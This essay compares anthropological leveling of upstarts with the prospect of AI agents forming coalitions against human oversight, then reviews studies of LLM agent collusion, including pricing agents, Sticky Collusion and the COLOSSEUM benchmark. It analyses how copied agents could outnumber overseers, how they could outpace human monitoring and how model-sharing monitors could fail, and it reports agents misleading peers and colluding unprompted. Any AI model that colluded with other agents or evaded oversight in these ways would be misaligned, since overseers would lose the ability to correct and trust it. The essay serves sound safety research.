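# AI Agents Forming Coalitions and Colluding Against Human Oversight

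## What is leveling, and why does it assume a lone upstart?

Members of a group practice leveling when they act together to stop one member from dominating the rest. Anthropologists know it best from small hunter-gatherer societies, where nobody holds much authority and people work to keep it that way. The would-be dominator is called the upstart. Usually this is one man, but it can also be a group. That possibility now matters in practice for artificial intelligence (AI), because companies run many AI systems and let them act with some independence, so several systems might work together against the people who supervise them. Whether people could level such a group is easier to consider after looking at how they level a single man.

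The main theory of leveling comes from Christopher Boehm (1931–2021), an American anthropologist who lived for several years among Serbs in Herzegovina and later studied wild chimpanzees. Boehm wanted to explain why people in independent communities of a few dozen to a few hundred seem to live as political equals, when the African great apes live in hierarchies and so do people in chiefdoms, kingdoms and states. In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, Boehm (1993) argued that these communities do have a hierarchy, but one in which the followers dominate their leaders. He called this a reverse dominance hierarchy. In *Hierarchy in the Forest*, Boehm (1999) described it as a bizarre arrangement in which "the weak combine forces to actively dominate the strong."

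People tend to dominate others but hate being dominated. Teaching notes on Boehm from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville turn this into a maxim: dominate if you can, but by all means avoid being dominated. Most people in a group can't expect to come out on top, so they have good reason to settle for equality and enforce it. Nearly everyone except the upstart joins a coalition, a set of parties that coordinate their actions toward an outcome they all favor. They also need to agree on what counts as an offense. In an essay on the origins of morality, Boehm proposes that language made this possible, because people who can talk can define forbidden conduct and keep track of it. He thinks bullying, rather than incest, was probably the first thing they condemned. The coalition then punishes offenders, and it has to keep doing so because ambitious people keep turning up.

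Boehm's "equals" are mostly adult men, though he thinks women in foraging bands had far more political weight than women in ancient Athens. He also assumes that humans lived this way for thousands of generations, until about twelve thousand years ago. He admits that anyone writing about Stone Age politics has to infer it from living foragers and apes, and the living foragers are the firmer evidence.

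### The worthless ox

The best-known case comes from the ǃKung of the Kalahari Desert, who call themselves the Ju/'hoansi. In *Eating Christmas in the Kalahari*, Lee (1969), an anthropologist finishing his fieldwork, describes planning a Christmas feast to thank the people he had studied. He paid £20 for a black ox weighing about 1,200 pounds, which he calculated would provide at least four pounds of meat for each of 150 guests.

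Then people started coming to tell him how bad the ox was. A woman named Benǃa called it a bag of bones and asked whether he expected them to eat the horns. A group of young men told him it would hardly feed one camp. Lee wanted an independent opinion, and the next morning a cattle owner from another people, the Tswana, told him gravely that the animal was thin to the point of death. An old man with a reputation for violence warned that so little meat would start a fight. Lee looked for a second animal but couldn't find one, and by Christmas morning he was tempted to leave. When the butchers opened the ox, they found fat two inches thick. Everyone except Lee laughed, and the feast went on for two days and nights.

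The ǃKung insult each other's meat this way all the time. A hunter who has killed something big must come home, sit down quietly and say that he saw nothing much. The men who go out with him to carry the meat complain that he has dragged them all that way for a pile of bones, and he has to agree. Lee asked Tomazo, a fine hunter, why anyone would insult a man who was about to feed them. Tomazo answered that a young man who kills a lot of meat starts to think of himself as a chief and of everyone else as his servants, and that someday his pride will make him kill somebody. They insult his meat, he said, to "cool his heart and make him gentle."

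Lee came to see why he had been such a good target. He was the only source of tobacco in a thousand square miles, and he had sometimes cut off people who wouldn't cooperate with him, though never for more than a few days. He had real power over each of them individually. But they all told him the same story about the ox, and so did even the outsider whose opinion he trusted. The sanction also had limits. By Lee's account, people resented having him at the water hole but also dreaded his leaving, so they stood to lose something by driving him away and little by mocking him.

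### From ridicule to killing

*Protecting the tribe from dominant leaders* lists increasingly severe responses to an upstart: criticism, ridicule, disobedience, desertion, removal and assassination. Criticism and ridicule show the upstart that people have noticed. If he keeps giving orders, people can ignore them, which demands little of them and makes him look foolish. They can also leave, which is easy where bands constantly change membership anyway. Or they can strip him of his position as leader or expel him from the group.

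Boehm's 1993 article gives several examples of killing. Among the Hadza of East Africa, a single aggrieved man can kill by stealth, at little risk to himself. Aboriginal people in parts of Arnhem Land, in northern Australia, got rid of aggressive men who tried to dominate them. Another Australian group, the Iliaura, handed a quarrelsome man with a reputation for strong magic to a vengeance party from a neighboring people, the Arunta. The Yaruro of South America killed a "chief" who had made his own deals with outsiders. The ǃKung, despite their gentleness about the ox, have also executed extremely aggressive men.

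These cases come from a survey that Boehm began in 1982. It covered 48 societies, from small foraging bands to settled chiefdoms, and drew on earlier ethnographers' accounts. Boehm was looking for deliberate action by the rank and file, so he left out behavior that had the same effect without that intent. The Gebusi of New Guinea, for example, killed suspected sorcerers, who tended to be unusually aggressive. But Bruce Knauft, the anthropologist who studied them, doubted that they were consciously targeting aggressive people, so Boehm excluded the Gebusi and similar cases.

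That sensible rule makes the survey more believable about whether people level on purpose, but the survey is still a poor guide to how often leveling succeeds. A community where the upstart won would probably have stopped looking egalitarian before any ethnographer arrived, so the upstarts on record are the ones who lost. Boehm himself calls the ethnographic evidence for the project slim.

### Do people really do it on purpose?

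The main objection to Boehm's explanation, held by many anthropologists, is that circumstances keep small societies equal without anyone having to intend it. On this view, nomads can't accumulate wealth because they would have to carry it, and no one can control the food supply because food is scattered and unpredictable. Herders lose their cattle to bad luck, and in some farming societies gambling keeps redistributing money. Morton Fried, who made the case for hunting bands in 1967, attributed their equality mainly to the demands of a nomadic life in which small groups had to cooperate closely.

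Boehm replied that none of these mechanisms covers all the societies in question. Many egalitarian peoples are neither nomads nor foragers, and most of them aren't gamblers. As far as he could tell, all they share is that their local groups are fairly small and they believe in equality. This is a good answer to the claim that one automatic mechanism explains everything, but a weaker one to the claim that different circumstances produce equality in different places, and small size is itself a circumstance. A second worry is that many ethnographers didn't report much deliberate control of leaders. Boehm thought that where followers stay vigilant and leaders know it, control becomes so routine that a visitor hardly notices it. That may well be true, but it makes the theory harder to test, since a lack of visible control then counts in its favor.

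Still, Tomazo's explanation is hard to dismiss, because he knew what the insults were for and explained it without prompting from any theory. Most likely, people like the ǃKung level on purpose, and living in a small group makes it much easier. If nomadic life alone kept them equal, there would be nothing to apply to a modern society, let alone to computers. But if they do it deliberately, people elsewhere can try it too, though without the advantage of a small group. Boehm thinks that citizens of democracies still do it when they distrust their governments and hold on to their votes.

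### When the upstart has friends

Boehm writes that a whole community can readily kill a domineering man if it doesn't feud and the man has no "bodyguards" or loyal "police force." In feuding societies, a man's clan will avenge him, so anyone who kills a bully may start a war with the bully's relatives. Only the bully's own clan, which he was counting on to protect him, can put him to death without further killing.

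A similar pattern appears in ordinary life, without killing. In the Herzegovinian community where Boehm lived, brothers and cousins stayed put and women married in from other clans, one at a time. Each wife faced a group of men who had known each other all their lives, and she gained some authority only late in life. Among the Hopi of North America, husbands moved in as near-strangers and had little say in their wives' clans. But they kept a good deal of influence in the clans they were born into, which weakened the women there. Boehm uses both cases to make a point about men and women, but they also show that a newcomer without allies loses to people who already have them, and that allies can be useful even when they live somewhere else.

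States are the extreme case. Boehm dates the move toward chiefdoms with hereditary leaders to about five thousand years ago, and some of these developed into the first civilizations, whose rulers were often despots. A king can be just as arrogant as a young hunter with a big kill, but he has guards, so it is dangerous to insult him the way a band insults the hunter's meat. It is clear from the ethnography that allies make a leader harder to level, but finding exactly how many allies are enough requires formal models of alliances.

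So leveling seems to need at least five things:

- People can tell who the upstart is. Everyone in a ǃKung camp knows who killed the animal.
- The others outnumber him, and by enough that he can't fight them all.
- The sanction hurts him. Ridicule worked on Lee because he badly wanted the feast to go well.
- He can't win over enough of the others, whether through kinship, fear or tobacco.
- People are watching him, and they can talk about him freely among themselves.

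Even then, somebody has to do the punishing, which is a burden. Wiessner, in *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen*, used 308 conversations among the same people to study how they enforce their norms and what burden this places on them. People also find it difficult to act together, though this is at least manageable when there is only one upstart.

### What changes with AI agents

A model is a trained AI system defined by its weights, a very long list of numbers that determines how the system responds to input. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and can act through software tools. For example, it might search files, write and run a program, then send someone the result. People can run many agents from one model at the same time, and each running agent is a copy, or instance. Oversight is people's ability to see, judge, and correct or stop what AI agents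 do. An AI bloc is a coalition of AI agents acting against the oversight they are under.

The comparison with the Kalahari is a bit lopsided because people are formally in charge of AI agents, so a bloc that resists them looks in one way like Boehm's rank and file ganging up on the boss. In his account, the weak used coalitions and language against the strong, and AI agents can have both. The bloc is still the upstart because it would be escaping the limits people had set for it, and might end up with power over them that they never agreed to give. The anthropology doesn't show that agents will try this, but it suggests that if they did, leveling would lack a condition it assumes, which is that the upstart acts alone.

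A hunter who wants more allies has to persuade them, marry into their families or wait for his sons to grow up. An AI agent's allies could be more copies of the same model, which take little more than computing power to start, so we can't assume that the others will outnumber the upstart. People normally decide how many copies run, which is a serious advantage, but only while they keep control of that decision.

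Copying also makes it less clear that the sanction hurts. If someone stops one agent, the rest carry on, and the stopped one can be started again from the same weights. Ridicule looks even less promising, since it depends on the target minding what others think. But people have a sanction that no foraging band had. They can retrain or withdraw the model itself, and so change or stop all the copies they control at once. Withdrawing it would also stop the copies doing useful work, and people who have come to rely on that work may hesitate, much as the ǃKung both resented Lee and dreaded his leaving.

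Because copies share one model, it can be unclear who the upstart is. In a camp, the upstart is a particular man. If one of a hundred copies misbehaves, the fault might lie in that copy's instructions or in the weights. If it is in the weights, the other ninety-nine have it too and just haven't had occasion to show it, so removing the copy that was caught might accomplish nothing.

An upstart may also find it easier to win over enough of the others if they share its model. Lee couldn't find a single person to take his side about the ox, even though he had tobacco to offer. An agent surrounded by copies of itself may not need to offer anything, because whatever inclines it to act in some way could incline them too. The problem would be worst where people use AI agents to watch other AI agents and some of the watchers share the upstart's model. But sharing a model doesn't guarantee support,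 since copies might report each other, just as a clan sometimes turns on its own member.

Speed is another difference. Gossip in a camp travels about as fast as the man it concerns, and he can't hold a meeting without someone noticing. AI agents can exchange messages much faster than people can read them. This puts in doubt the last item on the list, that people are watching and can talk freely among themselves. People may be free to talk but still be discussing the first message when the agents have moved on to the thousandth. Unlike people in a ǃKung camp, agents that run on company computers can leave a written record of what they send, but a record only helps if someone reads it in time and gets the others to agree on what to do.

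## How do allies change the balance between an upstart and a group?

Suppose ten people have a strength of 1 each, an upstart has a strength of 4, and strengths add up. Any five of the people can then outmatch the upstart. If the upstart gains two allies as strong as itself, together they have a strength of 12, which is more than the ten people's combined 10, even though the people outnumber them by more than three to one.

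The people can still win if one of the three upstarts leaves the bloc. They lead by 10 to 8 if it stays neutral and by 14 to 8 if it joins them. But the remaining two can also recruit allies. If three of the people join them while the third upstart stays neutral, the bloc leads by 11 to 7, because each recruit adds to the bloc's strength and reduces the people's.

These numbers are made up, but sociologists and biologists have used similar sums to work out who will gang up on whom. Their models differ mainly in what counts as strength and how allies' strengths combine, and these choices can reverse the result.

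### Two against one

The simplest case has three parties. In 1956 the sociologist Theodore Caplow proposed that each party wants to control the others, that a stronger party can control a weaker one, and that the strengths of two allies add up. He also thought that a party that tries to force another into a bad alliance will provoke a better alliance against itself.

Caplow considered a group of three members, A, B and C. If A is the strongest, but B and C are equally strong and can outmatch A together, he predicted that B and C will unite, which is leveling on the smallest possible scale. If A is stronger than the other two combined, they gain nothing by uniting and A doesn't need either of them, so no coalition forms. If A is exactly as strong as B and C combined, they can block A together but can't take control, so each does better by joining A.

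The outcome is more complicated when all three differ in strength, say 4 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C. Shenoy (1978), in *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games*, put Caplow's reasoning into mathematical form by scoring each member on its share of the control that members have over one another. If B and C unite, B controls both of the others and C controls only A, so B scores two-thirds and C one-third. If B unites with A instead, A is the senior partner and B scores only one-third, so B prefers to ally with C. A also wants an ally but can't get B, and C scores one-third with either of them. C, the weakest member, is therefore sure to be on the winning side, and A, the strongest, may be too.

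The opening example has the same structure when one upstart stays neutral. The people have 10, the remaining bloc has 8 and the neutral upstart has 4, so any two of the three can beat the third. Under Caplow's theory, the neutral upstart won't stay neutral for long, but it could either join the people or return to the bloc.

Some evidence supports this way of thinking. William Gamson later developed a theory that agrees with Caplow's, extends to larger groups and fits the results of experiments by Vinacke and Arkoff. But Shenoy found that the predictions depend on who is already allied when bargaining starts. In four of Caplow's eight kinds of triad, Shenoy's version allows extra outcomes, which disappear if all three members start without allies. That assumption is fair for three strangers but less safe for copies of one model, which might be on the same side from the beginning.

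### Why baboons can level some males but not others

In *A model for leveling coalitions among primate males*, Pandit and van Schaik (2003) worked out when low-ranking males should gang up on a high-ranking one. In savanna baboons, their best example, males past their prime sometimes join forces to take a fertile female from a top male.

They rank the males from first to last and assume that each one fathers fewer offspring than the male just above him, by a fixed proportion β (beta). If xᵢ is the share of offspring that goes to the male of rank i, then:

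xᵢ = (1 − β) × xᵢ₋₁

When β is close to 1, the top male fathers nearly all the offspring, and when it is close to 0, the males do about equally well. The shares add up to 1, so a male can gain only if others lose. Pandit and van Schaik measure a coalition's strength by adding up its members' shares, which is odd because a share reflects what a male gets rather than how well he fights. They reasoned that males with more at stake fight harder, and that this matters more than differences in physical strength.

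A leveling coalition in this model doesn't change anyone's rank. It only makes the shares more equal. So it has to be stronger than the male it attacks, and every member has to end up with a larger share than before. With ten males and a β of 0.3, the top male gets about 31 percent of the offspring, the second 22 percent and the third 15 percent. The second and third could beat the first between them, but they have nothing to gain from a more equal distribution. The seven males below them do, and they have 32 percent together, so they can just about manage it. In general, if the lowest member of the coalition has rank p, the coalition needs more than this many members:

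ln(1 + β / (1 − β)ᵖ) / |ln(1 − β)|

Here that comes to 6.9, so all seven have to take part. When β is 0.6, the top male gets 60 percent, and the other nine can't match him even together. Since his share is always at least β, leveling becomes impossible once β reaches one-half.

The field evidence fits this fairly well. Top males in southern African baboon groups tend to monopolize the females, and these groups have no such coalitions. In East Africa, where rank makes less difference to a male's success, all the baboon populations have them. But the model predicts coalitions that are too large. In a group of eleven, the most common size is six, while real coalitions average between two and three. When Pandit and van Schaik added a cost of coordination, the model's coalitions became smaller, but their members ranked lower than the males in real coalitions.

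Human foragers form larger coalitions, much like the ones the model produces when coordination takes no effort. Pandit and van Schaik suggest that language might explain this, perhaps without the weapons and moral communities that Boehm thought were crucial. They admit that it is hard to judge how well their model does without rival models to compare it with.

This model assumes that high-ranking males under attack never form a coalition of their own, because nobody had observed baboons doing so and because males just below the top would probably rarely gain from it. That assumption is a problem when applying the model to AI agents, because a bloc of them would be such a coalition.

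In a follow-up, van Schaik, Pandit and Vogel (2004), in *A model for within-group coalitionary aggression among males*, considered more kinds of coalition. High-ranking males who join forces against lower-ranking ones are always strong enough to win, and van Schaik and colleagues expect them to do this to keep challengers down. A high-ranking male may also help a weaker one to rise. He gains nothing from it himself, so he should do it only for a relative, and only when:

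r × (the relative's gain) > (the helper's cost)

Here r is how closely the two are related, from 0 for strangers to 1 for identical twins, so a twin should help whenever the pair comes out ahead overall. Relatedness matters to baboons because they pass on genes. Copies of an AI model look a lot like twins, but this theory doesn't show that they care about each other's gains.

### When numbers count for more than strength

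Adding up strengths treats one fighter with a strength of 4 as equal to four fighters with a strength of 1. In an open brawl that's probably wrong, since four people can attack from several sides and spread out the blows they take. Gavrilets, Duenez-Guzman and Vose (2008), in *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution*, instead used a rule from the theory of warfare called the Lanchester-Osipov square law. A side's strength is its members' average strength times the square of their number, which is the same as the sum of their strengths times the number of fighters. Applied to the opening example, it gives quite different results:

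| Contest | Adding strengths | Square law |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people against one upstart | 10 to 4 | 100 to 4 |
| Ten people against three upstarts | 10 to 12 | 100 to 36 |
| Ten people against two upstarts, with the third neutral | 10 to 8 | 100 to 16 |
| Ten people and one upstart against two upstarts | 14 to 8 | 154 to 16 |
| Seven people against two upstarts and three people | 7 to 11 | 49 to 55 |

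Under the square law, the ten people have a clear advantage over three allied upstarts. Gavrilets and colleagues set each side's chance of winning at its share of the combined strength, so the people would win about three fights in four. But if three of the ten joined the upstarts, even two upstarts and their recruits would be slightly stronger than the remaining seven people. Three upstarts with the same recruits would have a strength of 90 against the people's 49.

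The model's main purpose was to find out where alliances come from. Individuals of different strengths fight repeatedly, and bystanders who notice may help whichever fighter they like better, without calculating whether helping is worth it. Those who win on the same side like each other more afterwards, opponents like each other less, and all these feelings fade with time. Alliances don't always form, but a strong one can appear quite suddenly if the group gets larger, or if its members notice more fights, help more readily or remember for longer.

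Members of an alliance do about equally well, but they may do far better than everyone else, so an alliance doesn't necessarily make the whole group more equal. In the simulations, the whole group became equal only when newcomers adopted the friendships and enmities of a parent or role model. Larger alliances then won more fights and attracted more newcomers, until one of them included everybody. In some runs, that alliance fell apart through internal quarrels soon after the last outsider joined, though it had been fairly stable while it still had outsiders to fight.

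That last result is a little worrying if it carries over to AI agents, because the people who oversee them could be the outsiders who keep a bloc together.

### Why would a bystander step in?

*On the evolutionary origins of the egalitarian syndrome* (2012), a later paper by Gavrilets alone, considers a bystander who sees a bully take something from a weaker member of the group. If reproduction is a contest, the bystander also loses when the bully gets richer. This gives the bystander a reason to help the victim, despite risking injury and getting none of the goods.

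Suppose each individual's share of the offspring is the square of its resources divided by the sum of everyone's squared resources. The victim has 1 unit, the bystander 2 and the bully 3. The bystander's share is 4/(1 + 4 + 9), or 29 percent. If the bully takes the victim's only unit, the bystander still has 2 units, but its share falls to 4/(0 + 4 + 16), or 20 percent. The bystander would therefore be better off if somebody stopped the bully, and its loss is greater in a small group.

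Helping a victim never benefits the helper immediately, so it may not be worth it. In slides on the model, Gavrilets gives the strength of a coalition of n members as their average strength times n^α (alpha), and reports that helping evolved when α was 3 or more. An α of 1 is plain addition, and an α of 2 is the square law. Two people with a strength of 1 each have a combined strength of 2 by addition, 4 by the square law and 8 when α is 3, so they are stronger than an upstart with a strength of 4 only in the third case. This is a demanding condition, but the model allows each victim only one helper, and Gavrilets expects that allowing several would make helping more common. Some bullying persists even when helping evolves.

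Pandit and van Schaik seem to disagree with Gavrilets about steep hierarchies. In their model a steep hierarchy makes the top male too strong to attack, while in his it gives bystanders more reason to interfere. Both could be right, since a group may have the strongest motive to bring down an upstart when it is no longer able to.

### Turning up and acting together

All these calculations assume that everyone on a side takes part and fights as hard as possible. Against a lone upstart this hardly matters, because five people are enough. The five may even do better without the others. *How Should We Understand Alliance Formation in a Multilateral World?*, a Chicago Policy Review article on military alliances, points out that when allies divide a fixed benefit, adding members to a coalition that is already strong enough only shrinks each member's share.

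Ten people facing a bloc of two upstarts, each as strong as four people, lead by only 10 to 8, so two absences would erase their lead. Each person may wait to see how many others join, and those who do join may not try very hard. PoliSciData's *Coalition Strength Depends on Effort, Not Just Military Size* summarizes work by Brenton Kenkel and Kristopher Ramsay, who argue that free riding and competition among partners affect how much states contribute to a military coalition. If the ten people each make three-quarters of their full effort, their strength is 7.5 and the two upstarts beat them. The bloc can have the same problem, and an upstart that holds back deprives its side of four times as much strength as a person would. An upstart's incentives determine what might make it defect, by leaving the bloc, refusing its part or reporting the others.

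Coordination also reduces a coalition's strength. Pandit and van Schaik assume that this loss grows with the number of pairs in the coalition, since any two members may have to come to an understanding. Two upstarts make one pair, but ten people make 45. Suppose that each pair takes 0.1 off its side's strength. The two upstarts then have 7.9 and the ten people only 5.5, so the people lose a contest they would otherwise have won. Adding more people wouldn't help, because an eleventh would leave the group's strength at 5.5 and a twelfth would reduce it to 5.4.

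A chain of command would help. If one of the ten gives instructions to the other nine, they need nine links instead of 45, which leaves them with 9.1 and puts them ahead again. Morey (2018) found something similar in a study of all wars since 1816, where coalitions did better when their members handed control of their armies to a central command. But a commander might become the next upstart, which is a problem for people who are trying to avoid domination.

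Language should also make coordination easier. *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies* (Calmettes and Weiss, 2017) simulates selfish individuals who want to dominate and resent being dominated. As their language improves, gossip turns their separate resentments into coalitions, until the whole population suddenly takes over from the dominant individual. But this may assume too much. *Avoiding the bullies* points out that coordination and communication require stable cooperation, which bullies tend to destroy. A bloc that could disrupt people's communications would therefore weaken them without beating any of them in a fight.

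### Stronger agents, and more of them

If strengths add up, a single upstart with a strength above 10 can outmatch all ten people. Under the square law, it would need a strength above 100. So if the square law holds, people can cope with a much larger gap in capability as long as they stick together and the upstart has no allies.

Copying takes this advantage away. Under the square law, six upstarts with a strength of 4 each lead the ten people by 144 to 100. Even weak copies can win if there are enough of them, because the law gives more weight to numbers than to individual strength. Twenty copies with a strength of 0.3 each would lose to the people by 6 to 10 if strengths were added up, but under the square law they win by 120 to 100.

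Copying also makes it easy to replace an agent that leaves. When one of the three upstarts changes sides, the people lead by 14 to 8 if we simply add up strengths. If the bloc can then start two more copies with a strength of 4 each, it leads again by 16 to 14. So winning over one agent doesn't help much unless people also control the computers that new copies would run on.

But if people can still retrain or withdraw the model that all three upstarts share, the bloc's strength can fall from 12 to zero in one step. A bloc of different models would be harder to stop, because people would have to retrain or withdraw each one separately.

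### What these models can show about AI

As the last example shows, a single number for strength leaves out a lot. An AI agent might write software far better than any person and still depend on electricity, computers and permissions that people control. We can't tell from a strength of 4 whether the agent can stop an engineer from switching it off. If it can't, raising its programming strength to 400 may not help, and if it can, the number of people on the other side may not matter much.

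Something like this may have happened in human history. Gavrilets and colleagues speculate that egalitarian societies gave way to states when control of weapons, information and food began to matter more in a conflict than the size of a coalition. The square law would no longer apply, and differences in strength between individuals would become much larger. For AI, it would then be more useful to ask who controls the important resources than how large each coalition is.

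None of these models is about AI, and the total number of individuals doesn't grow in any of them. Caplow's triads always have three parties, and Pandit and van Schaik's groups have a fixed number of males. In Gavrilets and colleagues' simulations, an alliance can grow through births, but every birth causes a death somewhere in the group, whereas a new copy of an AI model doesn't have to replace an existing agent. Gavrilets and colleagues also warn against carelessly applying their model to people today, who consider the downsides and risks before taking sides, as AI agents might too.

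The models can show which facts would make a difference. An alliance between upstarts can defeat a group that would easily have beaten any one of them, and a neutral party can decide the outcome even if it is the weakest. Whether numbers can make up for a lack of strength depends on how well allies fight together, and nobody has measured that for people against AI agents. Even in research on animals, Bissonnette et al. (*Coalitions in theory and reality*) think researchers still have to bring their models and field observations together. For AI agents, the observations have to come from tests and real incidents, and the first question to settle is whether agents side with one another at all.

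## When is cooperation among AI agents collusion, and how readily do they collude in tests?

People usually want AI agents to cooperate. They put agents in teams to divide work, share findings and check each other's results, so counting how often agents cooperate wouldn't tell us how likely they are to collude. Collusion is narrower than cooperation. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) starts from the usual definition in research on human collusion, in which several parties jointly depart from the rules set for them in order to gain an advantage at others' expense.

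Agents collude only if they coordinate, break a rule and gain something in a way that leaves somebody else worse off. The gain could be a higher test score or more of whatever outcome they are working toward, whether or not they enjoy it.

### What doesn't count

Suppose a manager asks three agents to fix a list of bugs, and they agree privately on who fixes which. This is authorized teamwork because they have broken no rule. If the manager had told them to work separately so that she could compare their results, the same messages could be collusion. Idowu and colleagues call the difficulty of telling harmful collusion from useful cooperation the "boundary problem" and think the distinction depends on context.

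Agents can coordinate tacitly, responding to each other without exchanging messages. Two shops do this when each keeps its prices high because it has seen the other match every discount. Agents that make identical errors aren't colluding if each would have made its error whatever the others did. To test whether two agents are coordinating tacitly, a researcher can change how one behaves and see whether the other changes too.

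A human attacker might also order a group of agents to break into a company's computers. The agents would coordinate and break rules, but they would be carrying out the attacker's plan for the attacker's benefit, so this is better described as misuse. The agents could still collude, for instance by agreeing to hide their failures from the attacker, but that would be a separate offense from the break-in.

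### Three hard cases

If two copies of a model review the same bad work and both approve it without any contact, they most likely share a blind spot. That isn't collusion, though the reviews still failed. It could be tacit collusion if each copy approved the work because it expected the other to do the same. To check, a tester can tell a copy that a person is doing the second review. If it approves bad work just as often, it probably wasn't counting on the other copy.

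In the second case, agents share answers on a test that each should take alone. This misleads anyone who trusts the scores, and it is plainly collusion, but only if the agents were told the rule. Even then, a forbidden message may be harmless. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) told 1,260 agents not to discuss their tasks with their teammates. Sixty did so anyway, but most of their messages pointed out a faulty test rather than seeking any advantage, and some were addressed to the team's leader.

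The third case is an agent that sees a peer break a rule and says nothing. It may not have understood what it saw, or nobody may have asked it to report such things. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that AI agents should be able to report wrongdoing and that the systems they work in should allow it. But even if an agent has a duty to report, its silence is only negligence unless it is part of an understanding with the peer. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) had agents play Liar's Bar, a bluffing game in which two allies can collude by agreeing never to challenge each other. Someone who sees only the silence can't tell whether it is negligence or collusion.

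### Programs that keep prices high

Economists began studying collusion between programs before anyone ran teams of AI agents, partly because markets offer a convenient benchmark. They can calculate the price sellers would charge if they competed, then check whether the programs charge more. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) dates the idea of algorithmic collusion to around 2015 and says it became a heated topic after a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues.

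Calvano and colleagues simulated sellers that used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries different actions and updates its estimate of how much reward each one brings. Nobody programmed the sellers to collude, and they couldn't send messages. Idowu and colleagues report that the sellers still learned to charge more than the competitive price.

High prices can last without an agreement if a seller that undercuts the others expects to regret it. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 per round while both keep their prices high. One that undercuts the other earns 15 in that round, but then the other cuts its price too, and both earn 6 per round from then on. If δ (delta) is how much a seller values a profit in the next round compared with the same profit now, keeping the price high is worthwhile when:

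10 / (1 − δ) ≥ 15 + 6δ / (1 − δ)

This works out to a δ of at least 5/9, or about 0.56. A seller with a δ of 0.9 is patient enough to keep its price unchanged, while one with a δ of 0.4 will undercut.

More recent studies replaced Q-learning with language models. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Fish and colleagues claim to be the first to test whether such agents reach high prices without anyone intending them to collude. Zeng and Rudzicz cite the work as a demonstration of collusive pricing. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested nine language models, and at least one kept its prices above the competitive level both in markets with two sellers and in markets with three. In a 2024 simulation that *Institutional AI* (2026) set out to replicate, firms run by language models divided up markets by specializing in different goods, again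 without direct messages.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that differences in patience between agents undermine this kind of collusion, because the less patient agent has more to gain from undercutting. It also notes that earlier studies typically used identical or nearly identical agents, so they may overstate how easily agents from different companies would collude. But copies of one model with the same instructions are nearly identical, so the earlier studies may be the better guide to how they would behave.

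Pricing agents coordinate at buyers' expense, but they may not be breaking a rule. If they were told only to maximize profit, they are following their instructions. Economists still call this collusion, and it would meet the stricter definition if the agents had been told to compete.

Once agents have started colluding, removing the original incentive may not stop them. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), agents that had colluded for a reward kept colluding after the reward stopped, even when they knew it had stopped. Replacing one partner didn't stop the other. While the reward was still available, the remaining agent also drew newcomers into colluding, including some that ran on other models. The collusion ended when the experimenters wiped the agents' memory or made the rule possible to satisfy, but it often continued if the agents kept part of their memory.

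### How Colosseum measures collusion

Most teams of agents don't set prices, so collusion among them needs a different measure. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a team falls short of the best result it could have achieved by cooperating.

They begin by writing the shared task as a distributed constraint optimization problem. Each agent controls certain decisions and picks from a fixed list of options, and a formula turns everyone's choices into a single score that the whole team should maximize. One of their tasks is called Jira, after software that programmers use to keep track of work. Each agent chooses one job, known as a ticket, or skips its turn. The team's score is:

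score = bonus for tickets done + bonus for urgent tickets − costs − penalty for duplicates

A ticket is harder for an agent if it takes a lot of effort, doesn't match the agent's skills or needs more time than the agent has. Each agent has this information only about itself, so the agents have to talk before they choose.

Nakamura and colleagues then calculate three quantities:

- Overall regret is the best possible team score minus the actual one.
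- An agent's own regret is the most it could have earned, if everyone else's choices stayed the same, minus what it did earn.
- Coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside the coalition minus the average regret of those inside.

Suppose five tickets are worth 10, 9, 8, 7 and 3 points, and four agents can take one each. The penalty for duplicates is so large that no agent gains by taking a ticket another has taken. The best possible team score is 34. Agents A and B form a coalition, take the 10 and the 9, and mislead the others into thinking the 8 is taken. C therefore takes the 7 and D takes the 3, which gives the team 29 points and an overall regret of 5. A and B couldn't have done better by switching, so their regret is 0. With the unclaimed 8, C would have earned one point more and D five more, so their average regret is 3. The coalition advantage is 3 − 0 = 3.

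If C and D had taken the 8 and the 7 instead, the advantage would be 0, although A and B would still have the best tickets. So this measure can miss a coalition that simply gets to the good tickets first. The advantage would also be 3 if C and D had misread the list on their own, so it needs to be compared with the advantage in a team that has no coalition.

An agent can also be partly loyal to the team. Nakamura and colleagues describe this with a weight λ (lambda):

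agent's objective = (1 − λ) × team's objective + λ × coalition's objective

An agent works only for the team when λ is 0 and only for the coalition when λ is 1. Collusion counts as unprompted when an agent's instructions set λ to 0 but the agent behaves as if λ were higher.

### What the agents in Colosseum did

Nakamura and colleagues ran 19 models on the same ten random versions of the task under three conditions. In the control condition, all the agents talked on one public channel. In the unprompted condition, two randomly chosen agents also had a private channel, with no hint that they should use it to collude. In the prompted condition, the experimenters told the pair to maximize its joint reward. A separate model, GPT-5.4, read the conversations and scored them for collusion from 0 to 5.

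Most of the agents favored the pair when instructed to. The pair's advantage was higher than in the control condition for 15 of the 19 models, and the collusion score rose by at least one point for 15 of the 19.

Without those instructions, the evidence that most models show a propensity to collude is much weaker than the summary of *COLOSSEUM* suggests. The advantage rose for 11 of the 19 models, but we would expect it to rise for about half of them by chance. The average rise was 0.31 (95 percent confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19), so the private channel had no detectable effect on what the agents gained. It did affect what they wrote, raising the collusion score by 0.51 (interval 0.35 to 0.71).

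Even that increase is hard to interpret. On one of the scoring scales, a 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. In one unprompted message that Nakamura and colleagues quote, an agent just tells its partner which job it is taking and suggests they avoid duplicates. The private channel also gave the pair more room to communicate, and the experiment can't fully separate the effect of that extra room from the effect of secrecy.

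GPT-4.1-mini may be an exception. Nakamura and colleagues ran it on 50 versions of the task, and the private channel raised the pair's advantage by 2.18 (interval 0.07 to 4.30). But they had picked this model because its first result was high, and they call the finding exploratory. The effect tended to be weaker in larger models.

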